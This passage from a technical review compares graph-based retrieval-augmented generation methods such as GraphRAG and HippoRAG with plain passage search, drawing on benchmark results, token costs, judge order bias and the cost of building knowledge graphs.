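where $W_{ij}$ is 1 divided by the number of links of entity $j$ if $j$ has a link to $i$, and 0 otherwise. HippoRAG sets $c$ to 0.5. Take the five control triples again, let the walker follow links in both directions, and start at Fjord Cheese.

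In the first step, half of the probability returns to Fjord Cheese and the other half moves to Lind Dairy, its only neighbour. In the second step, half of the total again returns to Fjord Cheese. Another 0.25 moves from Fjord Cheese to Lind Dairy, and the remaining 0.25 moves from Lind Dairy in equal parts to Fjord Cheese and Harbour Foods.

| Entity | Start | After one step | After two steps | Final value |
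|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fjord Cheese | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Lind Dairy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.299 |
| Harbour Foods | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| Nordhavn Group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Olsen Creamery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Skagen Butter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |

Each passage is then scored by adding up the values of the entities it mentions, counting an entity each time it occurs. With the final values, "Lind Dairy owns all of Fjord Cheese" scores 0.874 and "Harbour Foods bought 60 percent of Lind Dairy in 2021" scores 0.391. A passage that mentions none of these companies scores 0. The Harbour Foods passage now ranks near the top although it never mentions Fjord Cheese. Because the model reads the original sentence, the model also gets the 60 percent and the year.

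When asked who ultimately controls Fjord Cheese, the method gives Nordhavn Group, the right answer, the same score as Olsen Creamery and Skagen Butter, because the walk ignores the names and directions of relations. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest that future versions let relations guide the walk. Errors in merging also weaken the signal. If "Lind" and "Lind Dairy" were separate entities joined by a synonym link, with the purchase attached to "Lind", the final value of Harbour Foods would fall from 0.092 to 0.025, and without the link it would be 0.

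HippoRAG also gives rarer entities more weight by dividing each entity's starting probability by the number of passages that mention it. If a question names one company found in 2 passages and another found in 500, the first starts with 250 times the weight of the second.

Spreading weight through the graph with personalised PageRank improved retrieval on MuSiQue. The first five results contained 51.9 percent of the needed passages, compared with 41.0 percent when only the question's own entities counted. Adding a little weight for those entities' direct neighbours, without PageRank, lowered the 41.0 percent to 38.5 percent.

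Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also examined 100 of HippoRAG's errors on MuSiQue. Missing or incorrect triples caused 28, and the graph walk caused 24. The other 48 arose because the system starts only from the named entities in the question. For example, it took only "Windows 8" from "When was one internet browser's version of Windows 8 made accessible?" and ignored the browser.

HippoRAG 2, which Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, introduced, makes several changes to deal with this:

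- Software compares the whole question with the triples, and a language model discards the irrelevant matches. The entities in the remaining triples become starting points.
- Passages become nodes in the graph, each linked to the entities that the model extracted from it.
- Every passage is also a starting point, with a weight that depends on its similarity to the question.
- If no triples survive the filter, the system falls back on ordinary passage retrieval.

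For the Fjord Cheese question, the best match would probably be (Lind Dairy, controls, Fjord Cheese), so the walk would start from both companies and reach Harbour Foods in one step instead of two. The passage nodes also make up for some extraction errors. If the model missed the relation between Harbour Foods and Lind Dairy but extracted both names in other triples from the same report, the walk can still go from one to the other through the passage.

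### Which design choices matter

Nishida and colleagues changed one part of a GraphRAG pipeline at a time and measured the effect on answers. They used 1,500 medical abstracts and 4,051 Wikipedia articles in which people had already marked the entities and relations. They built graphs from these annotations and used them to generate 768 questions, such as which chemicals cause a given disease or what a sibling of Emily Brontë wrote. Each question had at least two correct answers. GPT-4o answered from the ten best-matching pieces of text and was scored on recall, the share of correct answers that appeared in its response.

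The best pipeline used hand-made triples. It grouped each entity with its direct neighbours into a community, then used a fixed template to list each community's entities and relations. The table shows the results when Nishida and colleagues replaced parts of this pipeline.

| Change to the best pipeline | Medical abstracts, % | Wikipedia, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini extracts the triples | 28.0 | 21.1 |
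| Leiden communities | 24.4 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini writes the reports | 33.5 | 26.5 |
| All three | 4.8 | 14.5 |

On the medical abstracts, each change lowered the score by more than 20 points. Templates beat written summaries because they never leave out a fact. They were also much faster: a model took almost ten hours to write reports for the Leiden communities of the Wikipedia graph, while the template needed about four seconds. Leiden communities in the medical graph averaged 9.6 entities, large enough that they tended to obscure individual facts. Making every triple its own community separated facts that belong together and scored lower than grouping each entity with its neighbours.

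Nishida and colleagues also trained small models specifically for extraction. On the medical abstracts, GPT-4o-mini found 90 percent of the relations, but only 38 percent of those it wrote down were correct. The small models found 70 percent, and 66 percent of those they wrote down were correct. With Leiden communities and written reports, they also led to better answers (7.7 against 4.8 percent). False triples can evidently do more harm than missing ones. However, training the small models took hundreds of annotated documents, which few organisations have, and a current large model would probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o-mini.

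The best scores are an upper bound because the questions came from the same hand-made triples that produced those scores, so that graph was certain to contain every answer. Nishida and colleagues at one point credit the scores to the trained extractors, but their tables show that the hand-made triples produced them. Recall also doesn't penalise wrong answers in a long list. The study is good evidence about which parts of a pipeline matter, but weaker evidence about how well any pipeline would work on an organisation's own documents.

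A smaller comparison also suggests that more triples are not always better. Chaudhary and colleagues compared GraphRAG with two older tools, spaCy with hand-written grammar patterns and the open extraction module of Stanford's CoreNLP. CoreNLP extracted many more triples than spaCy, but a human expert rated the answers based on them slightly lower, at 4.00 out of 5 against 4.25. GraphRAG got 4.46. All the ratings come from four questions about the same relationship in part of one Shakespeare play, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

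On 50 questions about ten short documents, GraphRAG's answers also overlapped most with the reference answers, with an F1 of 22.6 against 17.1 for spaCy and 16.0 for CoreNLP. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extraction, because GraphRAG's answers also drew on its descriptions and summaries, while the other two supplied only triples. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the generated answers above the dataset's own correct ones, which suggests that it rewarded length and style.

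### The limit from information theory

A graph computed only from documents can't contain more information about an answer than the documents do. Let $A$ be the answer to a question, $D$ the documents and $G$ the graph. The mutual information $I(A;D)$ measures, in bits, how much reading $D$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. The chain rule for mutual information allows two ways of splitting what the documents and the graph tell a reader together:

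$$I(A;D,G) = I(A;D) + I(A;G \mid D) = I(A;G) + I(A;D \mid G)$$

If software made the graph from the documents alone, the graph adds nothing for someone who already has the documents, so $I(A;G \mid D) = 0$. The last term can't be negative. It follows that

$$I(A;G) \le I(A;D)$$

a result known as the data processing inequality. The two sides are equal only if the graph keeps everything in the documents that bears on the answer.

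In the earlier case of an owner that sells a quarter of its stake, the loss can be measured in bits. If a user thinks Harbour Foods was equally likely to have started with 60 percent of Lind Dairy, and so lost control, or with 80 percent, and so kept it, the user has exactly one bit of uncertainty. The sentence about the purchase removes that bit, but the bare control triple does not reduce the uncertainty at all.

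The inequality compares a reader of the whole graph with a reader of all the documents, but a language model usually sees only a few pieces of either. So a graph can still lead to better answers by making the right evidence easier to find, as personalised PageRank does with the purchase report. It can also store results, such as community summaries or derived facts, that the model would otherwise have to work out for every question. These benefits should shrink as models get better at reading long texts and searching repeatedly.

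The limit also stops applying when the graph includes information from outside the documents. A model may have learned in training that "Lind" is short for Lind Dairy. The control rule comes from whoever wrote the ontology, and a curator may correct an error in the documents. If $K$ is all such outside knowledge, the bound becomes $I(A;G) \le I(A;D,K)$. The template reports in Nishida and colleagues' study included entity definitions from MeSH or DBpedia, so part of the reports' advantage may have come from those definitions. Outside knowledge can also be wrong, as the description of NeoChip's ownership may be. If the same model extracts the triples and answers the questions, it could in principle have applied its own knowledge while reading the passages.

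A system that keeps the passages alongside the graph avoids this loss of information, since $I(A;D,G)$ equals $I(A;D)$ when the graph comes from the documents alone. The model then has to detect when a triple lacks the detail needed to answer the question and go back to the passage.

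## Graphs and passages compared on the same questions

A graph extracted from documents adds no information to them, so it can help only by making the right evidence easier to find or use. A fair test of graphs against passages uses the same documents, questions and answering model for both.

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods on the same questions in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*. They cut the documents into passages of about 256 tokens, had GPT-4o-mini extract the graphs, and by default retrieved the ten best matches with the same embedding model. Llama 3.1 8B then answered from what each method retrieved. The methods included passage search, Microsoft's GraphRAG, HippoRAG 2, and retrieval of triples with or without their source text. They also included RAPTOR, which summarises groups of similar passages and then repeats the process on the summaries, without using entities or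 relations.

Most questions in Natural Questions need a single fact, while HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG consist of multi-hop questions.

| Method | Natural Questions, F1 | HotpotQA, F1 | MultiHop-RAG, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage search | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
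| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |
| RAPTOR | 60.0 | 61.3 | 68.8 |

Triples alone scored about half as high as passages on Natural Questions and less than half as high on HotpotQA. Much of the loss happened during extraction, since the extracted graphs contained only about 66 percent of the answer entities. Retrieval then missed many of the rest. On Natural Questions, the retrieved triples contained the answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the retrieved passages. A better extractor would narrow this gap, and the result is weak evidence about a curated graph that already contains the answers.

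The methods that keep text in the evidence did much better. Local search and HippoRAG 2 were a little behind passage search on single facts but 2 to 3 points ahead on multi-hop questions. RAPTOR has no entity graph but had similar results, so part of the multi-hop gain may come from summarising or grouping text rather than from relations.

Scores on MultiHop-RAG differ widely between types of question, which the overall scores don't show. Some of its questions can't be answered from the documents, and the right response is to say so.

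| Method | Inference, % | Comparison, % | Time, % | Unanswerable, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage search | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 86.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 91.5 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 |

Graph methods gained about 20 points on questions about time but lost 10 to 16 on unanswerable ones. Global search gave an answer to four out of five unanswerable questions. A benchmark with few such questions will favour graph methods, so an organisation choosing a system needs to consider how often its users ask about things its documents don't cover.

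The gain on multi-hop questions also did not appear in NovelQA, a set of questions about novels. Passage search, local search and HippoRAG 2 all scored between 47 and 48 percent on its multi-hop questions. On its questions about details, passage search scored 8 points higher than local search.

### Giving passages the same number of tokens

On MultiHop-RAG, ten passages came to 3,631 tokens, while ten entities with their descriptions, relations and community summaries came to 9,770. Han and colleagues therefore reran passage search with enough passages to match the longer input, this time using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to generate the answers.

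| Evidence | Inference, % | Comparison, % | Time, % | Unanswerable, % | Overall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passages | 94.9 | 56.3 | 25.7 | 91.4 | 65.8 |
| Passages, same length as local search | 96.0 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 88.7 | 71.0 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 92.0 | 60.2 | 49.1 | 88.7 | 71.2 |

When both methods got the same number of tokens, the graph's overall lead shrank from more than 5 points to 0.2. On questions about time, adding passages closed about three quarters of the gap. Han and colleagues conclude that input length can't fully explain the differences between the methods. That is true for the questions about time, but input length explains nearly all of the overall difference, and many published comparisons don't control for it.

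GPT-4o-mini extracted the graph in that test. When GPT-4o extracted it instead, local search reached 75.1 percent, 4 points ahead of passages with the longer input, but its score on unanswerable questions fell to 81.1 percent. The better graph didn't help the smaller Llama model, whose score stayed at about 69 percent. So a better extractor can restore some of the graph's lead, at least if the model reading the evidence is good enough to use it.

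Passages and graphs also succeed on partly different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6 percent of the questions got a correct answer only from local search, and another 11.6 percent only from passage search. Han and colleagues tried combining the methods in two ways. When a model classified each question and sent it to one method, the score was 1.1 percent higher than that of the best single method. When the answering model received the evidence from both, the score was 6.4 percent higher. The second approach requires running both searches for every question. It also gives the answering model more text, which by itself had raised the score of passage search.

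HippoRAG 2 made similarly small gains over passage search in two further tests, one on long documents and one on records of long conversations. In the first, it answered 40.3 percent of the questions that drew on several documents, against 35.1 percent for passage search, but 33.8 percent of the questions about a single document, against 37.5 percent. On the conversations, it scored 52.5 against 51.1 but used 17.4 million tokens against 4.9 million, mostly because it called a language model during retrieval.

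### Harder questions about novels and cancer guidelines

Supporters of graphs could reply that these question sets are too easy to show what a graph is good for. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *When to Use Graphs in RAG* and offer a harder test, GraphRAG-Bench. They write that a typical multi-hop question only requires collecting a few separate facts, whereas explaining why a company failed in some market means combining financial reports and information about competitors and regulation into one account.

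The benchmark draws on lesser-known novels from before the twentieth century, chosen because models are less likely to remember them, and on American clinical guidelines on cancer, which are far more tightly organised. It has four types of question: fact retrieval, complex reasoning across several facts, summarising, and creative writing that stays faithful to the source, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. The table gives accuracy, which combines similarity of meaning to a reference answer with factual agreement. Passage search includes a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages by relevance.

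| Task | Novels: passages | Novels: HippoRAG 2 | Novels: GraphRAG, local | Guidelines: passages | Guidelines: HippoRAG 2 | Guidelines: GraphRAG, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Summaries | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| Creative writing | 38.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |

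Passages and the best graph system scored nearly the same on simple facts. On summaries of the novels, HippoRAG 2 and Microsoft's local search each scored about 13 points higher than passages. On complex reasoning about the novels, HippoRAG 2 scored more than 10 points higher than passages, and five of the seven graph systems in the main test beat passages.

On the guidelines, HippoRAG 2 led in complex reasoning by only about 3 points, and Microsoft's local search did much worse than passage search on every task. These results are surprising because Xiang and colleagues included the guidelines for their explicit hierarchies, which should suit graphs. This may be because well-organised text is also easy to search as text. A guideline probably states a drug, its dose and the condition it treats close together, while a novel may mention a character's motive two hundred pages before the act it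 explains.

The questions themselves may favour graphs, because Xiang and colleagues generated them from structure that a model had extracted:

1. GPT-4.1 turned each text into a set of entities and relations.
2. The researchers joined related triples into chains.
3. A model wrote questions from them. For the novels, its instructions for complex questions were to use at least three triples and to infer nothing that the triples did not state.
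4. GPT-4.1 added background from the source passage to each question, and models and people checked the evidence and answers.

A fact that doesn't fit into a triple can't easily become a question under this procedure. From the report about Harbour Foods, the procedure would readily produce "Who controls the company that owns Fjord Cheese?" but probably not "How large a stake did Harbour Foods buy?" The bias is only partial, because every system under test had to build its own graph instead of using the one behind the questions. The instructions also required three triples for complex questions, but those about novels rest on 2.6 on average.

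Xiang and colleagues also counted the tokens that each method put into the prompt. For the novels, the average per question was:

| Method | Tokens per question |
|---|---|
| Passage search | 879 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1,008 |
| RAPTOR | 3,441 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 4,204 |
| HippoRAG | 7,208 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 38,707 |
| LightRAG | 100,832 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 331,375 |

Fast-GraphRAG and LightRAG are two cheaper alternatives to Microsoft's system. The largest figures are uncertain, since the paper's text gives prompts of up to about 40,000 tokens for global search and about 10,000 for LightRAG. Even so, every graph system put more tokens into the prompt than passage search did, which undermines the claim that graphs give models more compact evidence than text does. Only HippoRAG 2's prompts were close in length to those of passage search. Its leads on complex reasoning and summaries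 of the novels therefore can't come from reading more text, so they are the benchmark's strongest results in favor of graphs.

### How good the passage search is

A graph method can look good because it is compared with poor passage search. On GraphRAG-Bench's fact questions about the novels, for example, HippoRAG retrieved 80.4 percent of the needed evidence and plain passage search retrieved 61.4 percent. Adding a reranker raised passage search to 83.2 percent, which erased HippoRAG's 19-point lead.

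Han and colleagues found that reranking and letting the model search several times generally helped every method. Neither changed their main result, that passages are better for single facts and graphs are usually better for multi-hop questions. Fan and colleagues similarly found that repeated searching narrows the gap on complex questions but doesn't close it.

The embedding model matters too. Han and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which was already old when the first version of their paper appeared. Tuora, Galiński and colleagues (2026), in *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG*, used the newer Qwen3-Embedding-4B and had GPT-OSS-120B write all the answers with the same prompt. The Samsung researchers also presented their own method, UnWeaver, which extracts entities with descriptions, merges those with the same name, and links each to its passages, but records no relations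 between entities. For each question, it finds the entities whose descriptions match best and returns the passages linked to the largest number of them.

The score is an F1 from 0 to 100. A model splits the answer and the reference into claims and checks which ones match. For comparison, Tuora and colleagues also ran the answering model with no evidence and with exactly the right passages.

| Question set | No evidence | Microsoft's GraphRAG | Passage search | UnWeaver | HippoRAG 2 | Right passages |
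|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 21.4 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 47.7 |
| eManual | 17.9 | 34.2 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 46.8 | 53.2 |
| Tech-QA | 20.5 | 28.5 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| MuSiQue | 14.8 | 13.5 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 22.0 | 21.8 |

Passage search was among the three best methods on all four question sets, and Microsoft's GraphRAG was the worst retrieval method on each. On MuSiQue, the only multi-hop set, GraphRAG scored below the model with no evidence. Passage search achieved between 63 and 89 percent of the gain that came from giving the model the right passages instead of no evidence.

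HippoRAG 2 did better than passages on MuSiQue, which agrees with the earlier results on multi-hop questions, and on Tech-QA, a set of single-hop technical questions. It used 5.6 times as many prompt tokens at question time on MuSiQue. Tuora and colleagues replaced UnWeaver's selection step with personalised PageRank, the graph walk that HippoRAG 2 uses, and got lower scores on all four sets. However, UnWeaver's index has no links between entities, so the walk had much less structure to follow.

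Small differences in this test are also hard to interpret for other reasons. Even with the right passages, the model scored only 21.8 on MuSiQue, perhaps because it answered in a full sentence while the reference answers are only a few words. On two sets, it scored higher with HippoRAG 2 than with the right passages, which shouldn't happen if the score measured only how well a method finds evidence. GPT-OSS-120B also judged its own answers, but since it wrote the answers for every method, a preference for its own style would have affected them all about equally. Tuora and colleagues add that the original datasets were made in a way that resembles passage search, which may have helped passage search just as generating questions from triples may help graphs.

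### A curated graph added to the documents

All the graphs discussed so far were built from the documents. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) also tested a graph that already existed. It compared nine setups on STaRK-Prime, a medical database with text descriptions of 129,000 diseases, drugs, genes and other entities, along with a graph of 8.1 million relations between them. One example question asks for a gene that takes part in a particular transport process, sits in a particular part of the cell and belongs to a particular pathway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the answers and listed the entities it selected as correct. The table shows how often the first entity listed was correct.

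| Arrangement | First entity correct, % |
|---|---|
| 1. Search of the descriptions | 61.5 |
| 2. Search of the descriptions, with each entity's direct relations written into its text | 69.7 |
| 3. Search of the curated graph only | 13.8 |
| 4. Descriptions and a graph extracted from them | 56.0 |
| 5. Descriptions and the curated graph | 65.1 |
| 6. Fixed pipeline: rewrite the question, search descriptions, rerank | 62.4 |
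| 7. Agent with the tools of the fixed pipeline | 65.1 |
| 8. Agent with description search only | 68.8 |
| 9. Agent with description search and curated graph | 60.6 |

(For arrangement 5, the figure is the best of four settings.)

The second arrangement, which used the facts in the curated graph without searching it, gave the best result. Software added a list of the entity's neighbours, grouped by type of relation, to each description. For the dairy example, this would mean adding "Controlled by: Harbour Foods. Controls: Fjord Cheese" to a text about Lind Dairy. The curated facts raised accuracy by 8 points, and writing them into the text worked better than storing them as a graph and traversing it at question time. However, the added lists cover only one hop, so they would not show that Nordhavn Group is at the top of the chain.

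The 13.8 percent for the graph alone shouldn't count heavily against curated graphs. The model picked out the entity names in the question, and software followed relations from them for up to two hops but kept at most 100 paths. Entities in the database have more than 60 relations each on average, so 100 paths can cover only a small part of the neighbourhood, and the search probably dropped many of the right answers. The trained planners and scorers that choose among triples might have done much better.

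Performance was worse with the extracted graph than with no graph (56.0 versus 61.5 percent). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the extracted graph being of lower quality than the curated one.

The test is small. The published percentages are consistent with 109 questions, which would mean the second and eighth arrangements differ by only one question. The standard error on a score near 65 percent is about 4.6 points. The results are therefore good evidence that the graph search gave no large benefit, but not that the second arrangement is better than an agent. They also cover only one field and one model.

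### Agents that choose their own searches

In the last three arrangements, an agent decides what to search for, reads the results and searches again if necessary. An agent with only document search answered 75 of the 109 questions correctly, about as many as any other arrangement in the test. Adding the curated graph as a second tool lowered the number to 66 and raised token use per question from 237,000 to about 466,000.

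Part of this loss occurred because each model call resent everything the agent had retrieved so far, including many duplicates. Chen and colleagues removed repeated triples and passages and merged relations between the same two entities into one line. With this clean-up and a limit of 500 paths instead of 100, the agent with the graph answered 64.2 percent correctly using 272,000 tokens. This score was higher than before but still below that of the original agent without the graph. The same clean-up lowered the score of the agent without the graph to 63.3 percent, making the two about equal.

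Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a large gain from graph tools. Their agent ran on GPT-5.4, the newest model that wrote answers in any of these comparisons. It answered 510 human-written questions about Wikipedia that required collecting facts from dozens of articles, such as one asking for every battle in the first three Anglo-Dutch Wars and its victor. One version of the agent could search passages by similarity and use a calculator. Another had about ten additional tools, for example to find an article by its title, list its sections, read its whole text, or find the shortest path of links between two articles. The agent was told to answer "unknown" if it could not find the information.

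| Tools | Fully correct, % | Containing an error, % | Remainder, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage search | 11 | 16 | 73 |
| Passage search and graph tools | 28 | 37 | 35 |
| None (answers from memory) | 34 | 59 | 7 |

The rest are mostly refusals. The graph tools raised the share of fully correct answers from 11 to 28 percent but also more than doubled the share with errors. The paper's abstract mentions halving the number of hallucinated answers, but that can't refer to the comparison with passage search. Of the answers that were either fully correct or contained an error, 41 percent were correct with passage search and 43 percent with the graph tools. So with the graph tools, the agent mainly attempted more questions and was about equally reliable on those it attempted. That is still an improvement, though less so for users who can't check the answers.

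The graph used by Wedge and colleagues is also quite different from those in the other studies. Its nodes are articles, sections, paragraphs and smaller pieces of text, and its relations record which section belongs to which article and which paragraph links to which page. It contains no triples about the world. Wedge and colleagues say that richer graphs built by language models were outside the scope of their comparison.

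A large part of the gain may come from being able to open a document. In early trials, the agent relied mostly on passage search and on the tool that returns a whole article, and it seldom used the others. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to encourage it to look at section titles first. An ordinary file system could supply whole articles and lists of sections, so the fair baseline would be an agent that can search passages and also open the documents they come from. For an organisation with a store of documents, giving an agent this access is the easiest improvement to try, since titles, headings and links usually exist already and don't have to be extracted.

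### Evidence retrieved and evidence used

Many studies score a retrieval method by whether the right evidence is somewhere in what it returns, but answers may not improve when this score does. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent that sent several searches at once and skipped passages it had already seen retrieved 94.4 percent of the correct entities, the highest share in the study, but put the right entity first for only 54.1 percent of the questions. The simpler agent retrieved 83.8 percent of the correct entities and put the right one first for 68.8 percent of the questions.

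Position in the prompt explains part of the loss. Chen and colleagues found that the correct entities Claude 3.7 Sonnet included in its answers appeared, on average, 10.5 percent of the way through the evidence, while those it left out appeared 36.8 percent of the way through. The model also tended to name a few typical answers when a question had many, especially if the wording suggested that only one was wanted.

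GraphRAG-Bench shows the same pattern. On complex reasoning questions about the novels, HippoRAG retrieved 87.9 percent of the needed evidence but scored only 38.5 for accuracy. HippoRAG 2 retrieved 69.8 percent and scored 53.4, and passage search retrieved 64.5 percent and scored 42.9. HippoRAG's evidence was longer and less relevant to the question, so GPT-4o-mini may have had trouble finding the useful parts.

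*The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Victoria, measured how often a model answers incorrectly even though the answer is in its evidence. The thesis studies KET-RAG, which gives the model about 10,000 tokens of entity descriptions, relations, community summaries and passages. For 500 questions from each of three multi-hop question sets, this evidence contained the answer in 77 percent of cases for MuSiQue, 81 percent for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 91 percent for HotpotQA. Depending on the set, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 23 to 67 percent of the questions correctly, and a 70-billion-parameter model 35 to 78 percent. The answer was in the evidence for 73 to 84 percent of the errors.

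Zarrinkia calls these reasoning failures, but reasoning was probably to blame less often than that suggests. The evidence could include the name "Nordhavn Group" because of an article about its new chairman, but lack the sentence connecting it to Harbour Foods. The model would then have the answer in its evidence but no way to derive it. The same problem occurs with passages. In Han and colleagues' test on HotpotQA, the ten passages contained the answer 88.6 percent of the time, but the F1 of the answers was 60.0.

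In Zarrinkia's tests, asking the model to break the question into triple patterns, in the style of a SPARQL query, improved accuracy by 2 to 14 points. For "Who controls the owner of Fjord Cheese?", the model would write something like (?owner, controls, Fjord Cheese) and (?answer, controls, ?owner) and then look for matches. Software could also shorten the evidence by about 60 percent by walking through the graph from the entities in the question and keeping only what it reached. Together with a step that picked the prompt by type of question, these changes let the small model match or beat the unassisted large one on all three sets, at about a twelfth of the cost. Graph structure was useful here, but it was used after retrieval, and the comparison doesn't include the same prompts applied to plain passages.

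In BRINK, about seven in ten failures occurred because no supporting path reached the model, while in KET-RAG most failures occurred even though the model had received the answer. KET-RAG sends far more text, so it misses less but gives the model more to sort through. Whether retrieval or reasoning looks like the bottleneck therefore depends partly on how much evidence the system sends.

### Model judges and the order of answers

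Questions about a whole collection have no single correct answer, so researchers such as Edge and colleagues ask a language model which of two answers is better. Han and colleagues tested whether the order of the answers affects the verdict by having a judge compare summaries from passage search and GraphRAG in both orders. The table shows how often the judge preferred the GraphRAG answer on QMSum, a set of questions about meetings.

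| GraphRAG method and criterion | Judge | One order, % | Reverse order, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search, comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 97 | 12 | 54 |
| Local search, comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 44 | 12 | 28 |
| Global search, comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 59 | 0 | 29 |
| Global search, comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Global search, diversity | GPT-4o | 91 | 91 | 91 |
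| Global search, diversity | GPT-5.4 | 59 | 56 | 57 |

When GPT-4o judged the answers, it often preferred whichever came first. A researcher who showed them in only one order could have concluded that local search is almost always more comprehensive than passage search, or that it almost never is, depending on the order. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order but still affected by it. Averaging the results from both orders, as Han and colleagues recommend, removes most of this bias.

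After averaging, GPT-5.4 preferred global search for comprehensiveness in only 3 percent of comparisons, whereas the judge in Edge and colleagues' study preferred community summaries in 72 to 83 percent. The difference in questions probably explains this reversal, which is too large to be due to order alone. Edge and colleagues asked about themes running through a whole collection, while most of the questions in Han and colleagues' sets concern particular people or events, and a summary of the whole collection leaves out the details needed to answer them. Global search kept an advantage in diversity, meaning the range of perspectives in an answer, but it was slight with GPT-5.4 as judge.

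Comparing the answers with human-written summaries supports the same conclusion. On QMSum, passage search scored 6.3 on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, while HippoRAG 2 scored 6.6, local search 5.6 and global search 3.2. All the scores are low, and shared word pairs are a crude test of quality, but the order in which answers are presented doesn't affect the score. Wording close to the source text does score higher, which probably helps any method that retrieves original passages.

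A model that judges its own answers may also prefer text in its own style. Wedge and colleagues avoided this by having Llama 4 Maverick judge GPT-5.4's answers, but their scores still depend on how well the weaker model splits long answers into claims and matches them with a reference.

### Whether the results hold for newer models

Most of these comparisons used models that were old by late 2026. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, which produced the most-cited results, date from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B date from 2025. Only Wedge and colleagues used a 2026 model to write the answers, and they didn't test an extracted graph.

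The existing evidence doesn't show the graphs' advantage over passages steadily growing or shrinking as models get stronger. Xiang and colleagues repeated part of GraphRAG-Bench with Qwen2.5-14B. On fact questions about the novels, Fast-GraphRAG beat passages by 60.1 to 46.7 with that model but trailed them by 57.0 to 60.9 with GPT-4o-mini. On complex reasoning about the novels, the best graph system led by about 11 points with either model, though the best system differed between the two. In Han and colleagues' tests on MultiHop-RAG, moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama widened local search's lead over ten passages from 2 to 5 points, but the 5-point lead disappeared when the passages had equal length.

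The poor result for triples alone depends on the extractor, and a 2026 model would surely put more than 66 percent of the answer entities into the graph. Newer models should also make better use of the evidence they retrieve. Canedo found that models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were hardly affected by irrelevant triples, whereas Zarrinkia's models often missed an answer in 10,000 tokens of mixed text. If models get better at finding the relevant lines, extra passages become a cheaper substitute for a graph. But GPT-5.4 with all its tools fully answered only 28 percent of Wedge and colleagues' questions, so collecting many scattered facts was still hard for a strong model in mid-2026.

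A more conclusive experiment than any of these would use a current model to extract the graph and write the answers, let the passage agent search repeatedly and open whole documents, and give both sides the same number of tokens. The questions would come from people who had read the documents but never seen the graph.

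## What it costs to build a graph

Graph methods answered some kinds of questions a few points better than passage search and others worse. Whether the better answers justify building a graph depends partly on the cost, which has fallen from dollars to a fraction of a cent per statement as programs took over the work from people.

### From experts to programs

A small group of experts wrote Cyc, one of the oldest knowledge graphs, in a formal language of its own. Heist, Hertling and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs on the Web*, put its total cost at 120 million dollars, or 2 to 6 dollars per axiom (a single formal statement). Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, estimated the cost per statement for several public graphs:

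| Graph | How it came about | Cost per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Experts wrote it | about 5.70 dollars |
| Freebase | Mostly volunteers wrote it | about 2.25 dollars |
| NELL | Software read web pages, with occasional human correction | about 14 cents |
| DBpedia | Software converted Wikipedia's infoboxes | just under 2 cents |
| YAGO | Software converted Wikipedia's categories | under 1 cent |

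Only the Cyc figure comes from a known budget. Paulheim estimated the costs of graphs such as Freebase and DBpedia from studies of what Wikipedia cost to create and analyses of how much work software takes to write. Freebase's volunteers were unpaid, so its 2.25 dollars is an estimate of what their time was worth. In a summary reproduced by Wright (2018) in *Great Innovative Idea*, Paulheim hopes that "many people will question those assumptions". Even the Cyc figure depends on which statements are counted. Dividing the whole budget by the 2.2 million statements in OpenCyc, the free version, would give 54 dollars each.

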